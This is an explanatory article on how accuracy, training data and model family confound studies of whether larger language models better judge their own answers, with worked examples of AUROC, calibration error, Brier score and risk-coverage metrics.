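# How accuracy, training data and model family confound studies of whether larger language models know what they know

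## What a size comparison measures and what can distort it

People use large language models to answer questions in medicine, law, programming and other fields, but a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers therefore give each answer an *uncertainty score*, a number meant to predict whether the answer is wrong, so that a user or another program can check or withhold doubtful answers. Low uncertainty means high confidence. *Self-knowledge* is how well a model's own signals separate its right answers from its wrong ones, beyond what its accuracy alone would produce.

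Many researchers have asked whether a model's self-knowledge grows with its size, measured in parameters (the model's adjustable weights). Most have concluded that it does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several earlier papers that found larger models better calibrated, meaning that their confidence is closer to their actual success rate.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 80 models, includes a typical size comparison. The researchers gave the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro to two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each answer, they sampled ten more from the same model and used the share that contradicted the original as its uncertainty score. They then computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower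 uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.628 for the small model and 0.817 for the large one.

The large model may know better what it knows, but it also answered 69.7% of the questions correctly, against 24.8% for the small one. The score therefore depends on picking out about 30 mistakes per hundred answers for the large model and about 75 for the small one, and many of the small model's mistakes are on questions that the large model gets right. The choice of score also matters. When the same team measured confidence by the hedging words in the answers, the order reversed, with 0.763 for the small model and 0.705 for the large one. The team attributes this to malformed answers from the small models.

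### Kinds of uncertainty score

*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts dozens of uncertainty scores into families. Size comparisons often use four kinds of score.

- **Token probability.** A model assigns a probability to every token (word piece) it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, and researchers often take the average per token instead, because otherwise a long answer looks doubtful merely for being long.
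- **Agreement among samples.** The researcher draws several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing in different words.
- **P(True).** The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of "True".
- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for a number, say from 0 to 100, alongside the answer. Hedging words, graded by a second model, are a variant.

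### AUROC, ECE and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. The last column gives the error rate if the model withholds every answer below that row.

| Confidence | Outcome | Share answered | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
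| 0.80 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.75 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.55 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.35 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.90 rank above all four wrong ones, those at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 rank above three each, and the one at 0.55 ranks above two. That makes 19 pairs, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

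The expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy as levels. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With two groups of five, the upper group has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the lower group has 0.53 and 0.40. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.13, so the ECE is their average, 0.09. With five groups of two, the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.23. Ten answers are far too few for a real study, but researchers also have to choose a grouping for real data, and two ECEs are comparable only if the researchers grouped the answers in the same way.

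The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among answered questions (risk, the last column of the table) against the share of questions answered (coverage, the third column). The area under the curve (AURC) is here the average of the ten error rates, 0.22, and lower is better. Some papers instead plot accuracy against the share of questions rejected.

Halving all ten confidences keeps their order the same, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve do not change, but the ECE (two groups) rises from 0.09 to 0.26. The AURC also depends on accuracy. Even with a perfect ordering, where the four wrong answers had the four lowest confidences, it would have been 0.11, because the mistakes still count when the model answers every question.

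### The deployment question and the self-knowledge question

For someone choosing a system to run, the *deployment question* is which one lets fewer errors through undetected. Accuracy should count here, because a model that makes fewer errors leaves fewer to detect. The *self-knowledge question* is whether one model judges its own answers better than another model judges its own. This comparison has to control for accuracy, or it will give a model credit for knowing more geography or chemistry.

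A model that answers fewer questions correctly can still be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, gave 1,000 medical entrance exam questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and to Ministral-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. In one set-up, each model picked the best of its own sampled answers and then rated it. GPT-4.1 got 44.5% of the questions right and Ministral got 18.9%, but Ministral's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.66 for GPT-4.1.

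But if an operator wants answers to half of the questions, Ministral gets only 18.9 of every 100 questions right, so even with a perfect confidence ordering, 31.1 of its 50 answers would be wrong, or 62%. GPT-4.1 would be wrong in 55.5% of cases with confidences drawn at random, so at this coverage the small model cannot catch up through better self-knowledge alone.

The comparison changes when an operator can tolerate few errors. If GPT-4.1's confidences were random, its error rate would never fall below 55.5%, however few questions it answered. If Ministral's confidences ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 21% of the questions with a 10% error rate. Kapikiran and colleagues likewise argue that a system with uninformative confidence has no safe operating point. Both models' actual confidences fall between random and perfect ordering. An operator therefore needs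 the risk-coverage curves at the coverage or error rate that matters to him, and the AUROC is a poor substitute.

### What can move the scores besides size

Four of a developer's choices affect the result of a size comparison: the number of parameters, the number of *training tokens* (word pieces in the training text), the *data mix* (the proportions and quality of the sources in that text) and *post-training* (everything after the first long training run, such as instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from a larger model). Each affects accuracy, and each may also change the model's confidence without changing its answers. Accuracy and confidence together determine the AUROC, the ECE and the risk-coverage curve.

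Post-training can change a model's self-report without changing its underlying answer or its parameter count. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example with a question about which coal is brown and fibrous. The model answered correctly both before and after fine-tuning. When the prompt first asked whether it knew the answer, the original model replied that it didn't, while the fine-tuned model still answered "lignite". One example proves little about the average effect.

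A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause acts. Accuracy mediates the effect of model size because more parameters raise accuracy, and higher accuracy changes the metric. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) nearly isolates this effect. The median stated confidence hardly varied with size, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell because accuracy rose towards that confidence.

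A *confound* is a factor that varies with size, is not caused by size, and affects the metric independently. Training tokens and data mix are confounds because developers choose them separately from parameter count, and often give larger models more text. *Model family* is another confound. Models released by one developer under one name and generation usually share an architecture and much of a training recipe, while two families differ in all of these at once. Kapikiran and colleagues chose five models from different families so that, as they put it, scale and training procedure would not be confounded within a single series. I expect that no single series can correct for the differences between families that this choice introduces.

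 With one model per family, every step in size is also a change of recipe, and the data cannot separate the two.

A researcher who wants to credit size with an improvement has to hold training data and model family fixed or adjust for them, because otherwise the estimate is wrong. An operator choosing between two finished systems doesn't need to separate these effects, since he gets all of them together either way. Holding accuracy fixed, by contrast, changes the question from how size affects the metric in total to how size affects it by routes other than accuracy. Researchers need the second quantity to study whether larger models know what they know.

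Matching models on accuracy can also reintroduce the confounds. If a model with 3 billion parameters is as accurate as one with 30 billion on the same questions, the smaller model probably had better data or heavier post-training, and either may also have affected its confidence.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim that self-knowledge improves with size goes back largely to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The study compared four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were trained with the same set-up on 850 billion tokens, so the design controls for training data and model family. It also mostly controls for post-training, since nearly all the results concern models without any. In a side experiment, models looked very poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning, but rescaling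 their probabilities by one constant largely corrected this.

Most of their measures improved with size. Calibration improved on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, and P(True) improved in almost all cases. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, and called this probability P(IK), for "I know". The largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions held out from training, and the AUROC generally rose with size on other kinds of task. But on programming problems, the spread of sampled answers became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models often found several different correct solutions.

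Kadavath and colleagues did not hold accuracy fixed, and it also rose with model size. They plotted ECE against accuracy across the BIG Bench tasks and found no noticeable correlation. But that plot compares easy tasks with hard ones, so it does not show how ECE changes when accuracy on the same task rises.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* argues that self-evaluation improves faster than answering as models grow. It bases this on the gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on answers with P(True) above 0.5, which widened with size. But that gap can widen a great deal even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that at every size 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass the threshold. A model with 2% overall accuracy then has 5% accuracy among the answers that pass, a gain of 3 points. A model with 50% overall accuracy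 has 73%, a gain of 23 points.

On some tasks, differences in accuracy instead put the larger models at a disadvantage. In arithmetic, school maths problems and programming, the smallest models got almost everything wrong, so they could look well calibrated just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. The paper notes this in its chart captions.

The paper's best evidence that larger models improve in more than accuracy is an experiment in which models of each size judged answers from models of every size. Larger judges did better. The share of correct answers can't explain the difference, because it is the same for every model judging a given set. But a larger judge also knows more of the answers itself, so it can use its skill at the task to check a small model's work against its own. The experiment also showed that small models' answers are easier for every model to judge, so a larger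 model judging its own answers has a harder job than a small model judging its own.

Another experiment held size fixed at 12 billion parameters and compared two models of similar ability trained on different data mixes. The researchers picked out the trivia questions that only one of the models got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other). So P(IK) depends partly on the particular model, but a difference of about 6 points suggests that much of it reflects how hard the question is for any model.

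Later comparisons found different trends, and they also differ in what else changes with model size. *BAS* (2026) found that larger models tended to have higher accuracy and lower ECE and AURC. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), the AUROC of a new score was 0.77 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.84 for a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found an AUROC near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.78 at 7 billion and only 0.81 at 72 billion, which looks like a threshold followed by a plateau. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-verification improved from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one, but a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters was less reliable than its size would suggest.

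## How rising accuracy changes calibration error and selective-prediction scores

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall merely because its accuracy rises towards its confidence, while its confidence stays the same. The area under the risk-coverage curve and several related scores depend on accuracy in other ways, and a short formula gives the size of the effect for most of them.

### Expected calibration error

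The ECE is never smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. In each group of answers, accuracy minus confidence may be positive or negative. Averaging these differences with their signs gives overall accuracy minus average confidence. The ECE drops the signs before averaging, so the differences can't cancel and the result is at least as large:

ECE ≥ |accuracy − average confidence|

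The two sides are equal when the model is overconfident in every group or underconfident in every group. The ten example answers tabulated earlier have an average confidence of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.60, so their ECE is at least 0.09 however they are grouped.

A model that states 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.35 at 60% accuracy, 0.15 at 80%, 0 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. Its AUROC is 0.5 at every accuracy level because its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If these were four sizes of one model, someone looking only at ECE would conclude that self-knowledge improved steadily, became perfect at the third size and then declined slightly.

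Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) write in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, a study of image classifiers, that grouping the answers keeps overall accuracy from affecting the ECE. This is true only if a model's confidence changes with its accuracy, and the constant model is a counterexample.

The stated confidence of small language models behaves much like this constant. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, gave 25,168 answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. For each question, the model gave a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence.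 The author shuffled the TruthfulQA options before the test because the correct one came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%.

The table shows the Qwen2.5 models on ARC-Challenge. The fourth column, added for comparison, gives the calculated ECE of a model with the same accuracy that always states a confidence of 0.90.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Reported ECE | ECE at constant 0.90 | AUROC |
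|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 |

Every model's median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tasks. If a model gave every answer a confidence of 0.90, the middle of that range, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be the difference between 0.90 and its accuracy. Across the 22 combinations of model and task, the reported ECEs range from 0.023 to 0.687, and this estimate differs from them by an average of 0.044. The largest difference, 0.11, is for Llama 3.2 1B on TruthfulQA. That model gave a usable confidence with only about 72% of its answers, and the reported ECE excludes the rest.

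Accuracy alone predicts most of the ECE trend. The Qwen2.5 models' AUROC shows that they also got somewhat better at ranking their answers, but their ECE would have fallen nearly as far without that improvement. The Gemma 3 models' ranking did not improve, at least on ARC-Challenge. From 1 to 12 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 25.5% to 89.2% and their ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.068, while their AUROC went from 0.516 to 0.509. The 12-billion-parameter model looks well calibrated, but its confidence is almost no help in finding its mistakes.

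Expected calibration error (ECE) also rises as accuracy falls when the same model answers different questions. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.043 on ARC-Challenge and 0.211 on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 19 percentage points lower.

### What recalibration can and cannot change

Researchers often recalibrate confidences before comparing models. They fit a formula on some questions with known answers, then use it to adjust the confidences on the rest. Two common methods work on the log-odds of the confidence, log(c / (1 − c)), which is zero at a confidence of 0.5. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number. Platt scaling multiplies them by one fitted number and adds another.

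Temperature scaling can't move a confidence across 0.5, because dividing a positive number by a positive number leaves it positive. If every confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, the ECE after temperature scaling must therefore stay above 0.5 minus the accuracy. This happened to eight of the 22 combinations. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, at 33.7% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, can't get below 0.163, and it reached 0.168. (The abstract says that all eight came within one percentage point of this floor. By the study's own table five did, and the other three missed it by 1.5 to 3 points.)

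The floor affects size comparisons because it applies only to models with low accuracy, which are usually the small ones. After temperature scaling, the Qwen2.5 models' ECE on ARC-Challenge still fell from 0.168 at the smallest size to 0.033 at the largest. Platt scaling has no such floor, and with it the size trend disappeared: the smallest model had an ECE of 0.022 and the largest 0.033.

Both methods preserve the order of the confidences (Platt scaling does so if its multiplier is positive, as it was in all 22 cases), so they leave the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged. For example, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge from 0.687 to 0.030, but the AUROC stayed at 0.516. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a non-decreasing step function, which can map different confidences to the same value. On average, it reduced the number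 of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. The resulting ties can change the AUROC and leave an operator fewer thresholds to choose from.

A model can also get a low ECE after recalibration without any self-knowledge, by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) included this constant baseline in a comparison of uncertainty scores for models that answer questions about images. After recalibration, every score had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, the same as the constant baseline, but the scores' AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.74.

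### Lower uncertainty is not better calibration

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a scaling law for uncertainty. They plotted average uncertainty against accuracy for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of different sizes, using four uncertainty scores: semantic entropy, two other measures of disagreement among samples, and one that combines disagreement with the model's own assessment. The larger models had lower uncertainty and higher accuracy, so the researchers conclude that larger models tend to be better calibrated.

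A model can become more overconfident even as its accuracy rises and its uncertainty falls. Suppose its average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95 while its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The gap between confidence and accuracy then grows from 0.10 to 0.25.

The study's tables also report ECEs, which allows a direct check. Each family has two sizes (1.7 and 4 billion parameters for Qwen3, 1 and 3 billion for Llama 3.2), and the tests are TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming). With four scores, this makes 24 comparisons of a smaller model with a larger one when the models answer without writing out their reasoning. The larger model had a lower ECE in 14 of them and a higher one in 10. Its ECE was lower in all eight comparisons on TriviaQA, but on GSM8K the larger Llama model had a higher ECE for all four scores. Some of the differences on HumanEval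 may be noise, since it has only 164 problems.

For another confidence score in these tables, the probability of the whole answer, rising accuracy made the ECE worse. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.290 for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.518 for the one with 3 billion. The probability of a whole answer is often tiny, and if nearly all confidences are close to zero, the ECE is close to the accuracy. The reported figures fit this pattern. The larger model was more accurate, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was wider.

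### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For a model with accuracy a that states the same confidence c every time, it is

Brier = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is a calibration error, and the second, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy, so no constant confidence can remove it. For the model that always says 95%, the Brier score is 0.363 at 60% accuracy, 0.183 at 80%, 0.048 at 95% and 0.012 at 99%. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score still improves from 95% to 99% accuracy, because a(1 − a) falls by more than the first term rises.

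A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has a Brier score of 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Lower scores are better, so this improvement requires no self-knowledge. A model whose confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can score lower at the same accuracy, and would reach zero if it gave every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer 0.

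### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The AURC also has a chance value and a best value that depend on accuracy. Let e be the error rate when the model answers everything. If the confidences carry no information, the answered questions are a random sample at every coverage, so their error rate is always e. The risk-coverage curve is then flat, and the area under it is e.

With a perfect ranking, the model answers all the questions it gets right before any that it gets wrong. The error rate is zero until coverage reaches 1 − e. Beyond that point, at coverage c, the wrong answers make up c − (1 − e) of all questions, so the error rate among answered questions is 1 − (1 − e)/c. Integrating this from 1 − e to 1 gives the smallest possible area:

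best AURC = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

At 60% accuracy, the AURC is therefore 0.40 at chance and 0.094 at best. (The ten-answer example gave 0.11 at best because its curve has only ten steps.) At 90% accuracy, the two values are 0.10 and 0.005. A model with 60% accuracy whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones scores only slightly better than a model with 90% accuracy whose confidence is no better than chance. It would score worse if the second model's accuracy rose to 91%.

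One result from Ou and colleagues comes close to a natural experiment. They tested Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters on GSM8K, first without and then with written reasoning. Without reasoning, a confidence score based on maximum token probability had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, and an AURC of 0.98. With reasoning, its Brier score was 0.250 with no variation, which is only possible if every confidence is 0.5. The ECE of 0.205 then implies an accuracy of 70.5%. The AURC of a constant score should be about equal to the error rate, here 0.295, and the reported value is 0.293. The AURC therefore improved by 0.69 even though the constant score could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

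The researchers report that written reasoning improved the AURC on GSM8K by 48% on average, and suggest that the reasoning contains useful signs of uncertainty. That may be true, but accuracy on these problems also rose a great deal, and the AURC can't separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effect of better uncertainty estimates.

A size comparison of two Llama models on TriviaQA shows the same problem. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter model, AURC improved for all 16 uncertainty scores, including the six whose AUROC fell.

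### Excess AURC

Excess AURC, or E-AURC, subtracts the best possible AURC from the actual one. A perfect ranking then scores zero at any accuracy. But Galil and colleagues point out that E-AURC is still sensitive to accuracy, and the formulas above show why. For a model with no ranking ability and accuracy a, it is

E-AURC at chance = e − [e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)] = −a ln a

On this measure, a model with useless confidences scores 0.322 at 20% accuracy and 0.179 at 80%. This chance value rises from 0.150 at 5% accuracy to a maximum of 0.368 at about 37%, then falls to 0.095 at 90%. Rising accuracy can therefore make larger models look worse on a very hard test, while it makes them look better on an easier one.

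E-AURC does handle one case in which several other scores mislead. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's predictions at 0.6 never makes a mistake. Yet A has the better ECE (0 against 0.40), Brier score (0.048 against 0.160) and AURC (0.05 against 0.23). B has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5) and E-AURC (0 against 0.049).

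### The area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve shows how well a score picks out one class of answers. If the aim is to find wrong answers, recall is the share of all wrong answers that the score flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Flagging at random gives a precision equal to the error rate at every level of recall, so the area under the curve is also the error rate, while a perfect score has an area of 1.

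Some researchers instead treat right answers as the target class, which makes the chance value of the area under the precision-recall curve equal to the accuracy. The choice of target determines which way accuracy biases a comparison between model sizes. When accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the chance value rises from 0.60 to 0.90 if the target is right answers, but falls from 0.40 to 0.10 if the target is wrong answers. If a paper reports the area without naming the target, readers can't tell whether it favours the more accurate model or works against it.

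In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, whole-answer probability for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had almost the same AUROC on GSM8K (0.621) as on TriviaQA (0.618), but its precision-recall area was much lower on GSM8K (0.076, compared with 0.367). Almost all of that difference is due to accuracy, since the model got only about 4% of the GSM8K problems right, compared with about 29% of the trivia questions. The researchers interpret the low precision-recall areas on GSM8K as a sign that uncertainty is harder to estimate in mathematics. That may be true for the Qwen models, since most of their AUROCs are also lower on GSM8K.

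The same study reports the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, which it classes as a ranking measure, and the AURC, which it classes as a coverage measure. In its tables the two add up to 100% apart from rounding, so they measure the same quantity, and a method's average over all seven of the study's metrics counts it twice.

### Coverage at a target accuracy

An operator who can accept errors in, say, 20% of answers may want to know a model's coverage, the share of questions it can answer within that limit. If the model's confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, it can answer all the questions it gets right, plus as many others as the limit allows. With accuracy a and error limit r, its coverage is then a / (1 − r), up to a maximum of 100%. If its confidence is uninformative, it can answer every question when its overall error rate is within the limit and none otherwise,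 so at a 20% limit its coverage jumps from zero to 100% when its accuracy reaches 80%.

Seifi and colleagues measured AUROC and coverage at 20% error for twelve models that read images, from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged three uncertainty scores over several sets of questions. AUROC varied little, from 0.67 to 0.75, while coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61. The models' accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 70.7%, so a perfect ranking would give coverage of 0.60 for the least accurate model and 0.88 for the most accurate. The researchers attribute most of the spread in coverage to accuracy.

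The Qwen3-VL models show this most clearly. As the models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, the AUROC of a token-probability score (the highest entropy at any token) fell from 0.66 to 0.63, but coverage rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Coverage alone would suggest that the larger model's uncertainty score had become much more useful.

Only P(True), the score for which a model judges its own answer, improved with model size. Its AUROC rose from 0.66 at 2 billion parameters to 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 billion and above. A refined version of semantic entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and the token-probability score between 0.67 and 0.68. All three scores were computed on the same answers from each model, so the error rate was the same for all three. Rising accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement in P(True), although larger models may simply be better at checking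 an answer about an image.

A model can reach high coverage under an error limit simply because it is accurate, even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* used 200 questions with known answers to look for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate on answered questions below 20% with 95% certainty. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task had one. Two of these were Qwen2.5 models on ARC-Challenge, with 99.8% and 93.3% coverage. Their overall error rates were 8.2% and 12.1%, so they would have met the limit by answering everything. The third, the largest Qwen2.5 model on TruthfulQA, needed its confidences to meet the limit, because it was wrong on 21.5% of all questions but on only 14.2% of the 43.6% that it answered above the threshold. At an error limit of 10%, no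 combination had a suitable threshold.

### AUGRC and the prediction rejection ratio

The ordinary risk-coverage curve divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions answered. The generalised curve divides it by the number of all questions, so that a withheld answer counts as no error. The area under this curve, called AUGRC, depends on the AUROC and the error rate in a simple way:

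AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

For a model with error rate e, the AUGRC is e/2 when the AUROC is 0.5 and e²/2 when the ranking is perfect. Both values shrink as accuracy rises. At a constant AUROC of 0.75, the AUGRC falls from 0.14 at 60% accuracy to 0.03 at 90%. The AUGRC is a reasonable summary of undetected errors for someone choosing a system to run, but it doesn't isolate self-knowledge.

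The prediction rejection ratio corrects for both ends of the scale. It asks how far a model has come from the chance area towards the best area:

ratio = (chance area − actual area) / (chance area − best area)

The ratio is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the accuracy. Values in between depend on which curve the areas come from. With the generalised curve, the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information to the AUROC and is distorted by anything that distorts the AUROC. With the ordinary curve, mistakes among the most confident answers count more. For the ten example answers, the ratio is 0.58 with the generalised curve and 0.62 with the ordinary one, so ratios from two papers are comparable only if they were computed with the same curve.

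### Values at chance and at perfect ranking

The table gives each score for large samples. The Brier score and the ECE depend on the confidence values as well as their order, so the table uses the best possible values for each ranking. For chance-level ranking, every answer gets a confidence equal to the accuracy. For perfect ranking, right answers get 1 and wrong answers get 0.

| Score | Chance, 60% accuracy | Perfect, 60% accuracy | Chance, 90% accuracy | Perfect, 90% accuracy |
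|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| AURC | 0.40 | 0.094 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| E-AURC | 0.306 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Precision-recall area, finding wrong answers | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Precision-recall area, finding right answers | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
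| Coverage at 95% accuracy | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

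## How rising accuracy changes AUROC

When AUROC is between 0.5 and 1, a change in accuracy can move it up or down without any change in self-knowledge. At any accuracy, though, uninformative confidences give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so many researchers regard AUROC as a safe way to compare models that differ in accuracy. Galil and colleagues, for example, write that it can effectively "normalize" such differences between image classifiers.

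### When accuracy doesn't matter

AUROC compares the confidence of a random right answer with that of a random wrong one. It therefore depends on how confidence is distributed within each group, but not on how many answers each group contains. If both distributions stay the same, a change in accuracy does not change AUROC.

In the ten-answer example, the right answer had the higher confidence in 19 of 24 pairs. Adding a copy of each of the six right answers raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. The right answer then has the higher confidence in 38 of 48 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.79.

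A researcher choosing which of a single model's answers to include can drop right answers at random without changing the AUROC, apart from sampling error. For example, a researcher with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones can keep a random 100 of the right ones and all 100 wrong ones.

A larger model, however, is more accurate because it correctly answers questions that the smaller model got wrong. These questions move from the incorrect group to the correct group, so both distributions change.

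### Which mistakes disappear

The effect depends on which mistakes the better model corrects. The wrong answers in the ten-answer example had confidences of 0.85, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35. Suppose a better model corrects one of them and all ten confidences stay the same. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70% whichever answer it corrects, but the AUROC can be as low as 0.62 or as high as 0.95.

| Confidence of the corrected mistake | Correctly ordered pairs | AUROC |
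|---|---|---|
| none corrected | 19 of 24 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 20 of 21 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 16 of 21 | 0.76 |
| 0.45 | 14 of 21 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 13 of 21 | 0.62 |

A model that now knows an answer would normally be more confident in it, so holding the confidences fixed exaggerates the fall. But even if the better model corrects the mistake at 0.35 and raises its confidence in that answer to 0.99, above all the others, the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76, which is still lower than before. The mistake at 0.35 was easy to distinguish from the right answers because they all ranked above it, and the three mistakes that remain are harder to distinguish.

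### Three models with perfect knowledge of their chances

The same thing can happen when every confidence equals the model's chance of being right. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, giving each answer a confidence of 1, 0.5 or 0, and exactly half of the answers at 0.5 are right.

| Model | Chance 1 | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 40 | 60 | 20% | 0 | 0.875 |
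| Medium | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55% | 0 | 0.955 |
| Large | 70 | 30 | 0 | 85% | 0 | 0.912 |

Only the questions with a chance of 0.5 (the toss-ups) keep the AUROC below 1. A right toss-up and a wrong one have the same confidence, so each such pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair. The small model has 20 right and 20 wrong toss-ups, which make 400 tied pairs out of 1,600. Since each tie counts as half, its AUROC is 1 − 200/1,600 = 0.875.

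The medium and large models each have 15 right and 15 wrong toss-ups, so both have 225 tied pairs. The medium model has 55 right and 45 wrong answers, which make 2,475 pairs, while the large model has 85 right and 15 wrong, which make 1,275. The same number of ties lowers the large model's AUROC about twice as much. All of the large model's mistakes are toss-ups, because it has no hopeless questions left to mark as such.

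No model could have stated better confidences for these questions, but someone who looked only at AUROC would conclude that self-knowledge improved from the small model to the medium one and then declined.

### The AUROC of a calibrated model

If a model's confidence on each question equals its chance of being right, a short formula gives its AUROC. Two questions picked at random have chances p and q of being answered correctly, where p is the higher. The model gets only the first right with probability p(1 − q), in which case its confidences order the pair correctly. It gets only the second right with probability q(1 − p), in which case the order is wrong. The difference between these two probabilities is p − q.

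Let D be the average difference between the two chances over all pairs of questions, and a the accuracy. Exactly one of the two answers is right with probability 2a(1 − a), so

AUROC = ½ + D / (4a(1 − a))

Such a model's accuracy is the average of its chances of being right, so its AUROC depends only on how those chances are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, D is 1/3, a is 1/2, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC could reach 1 only if every chance were 0 or 1.

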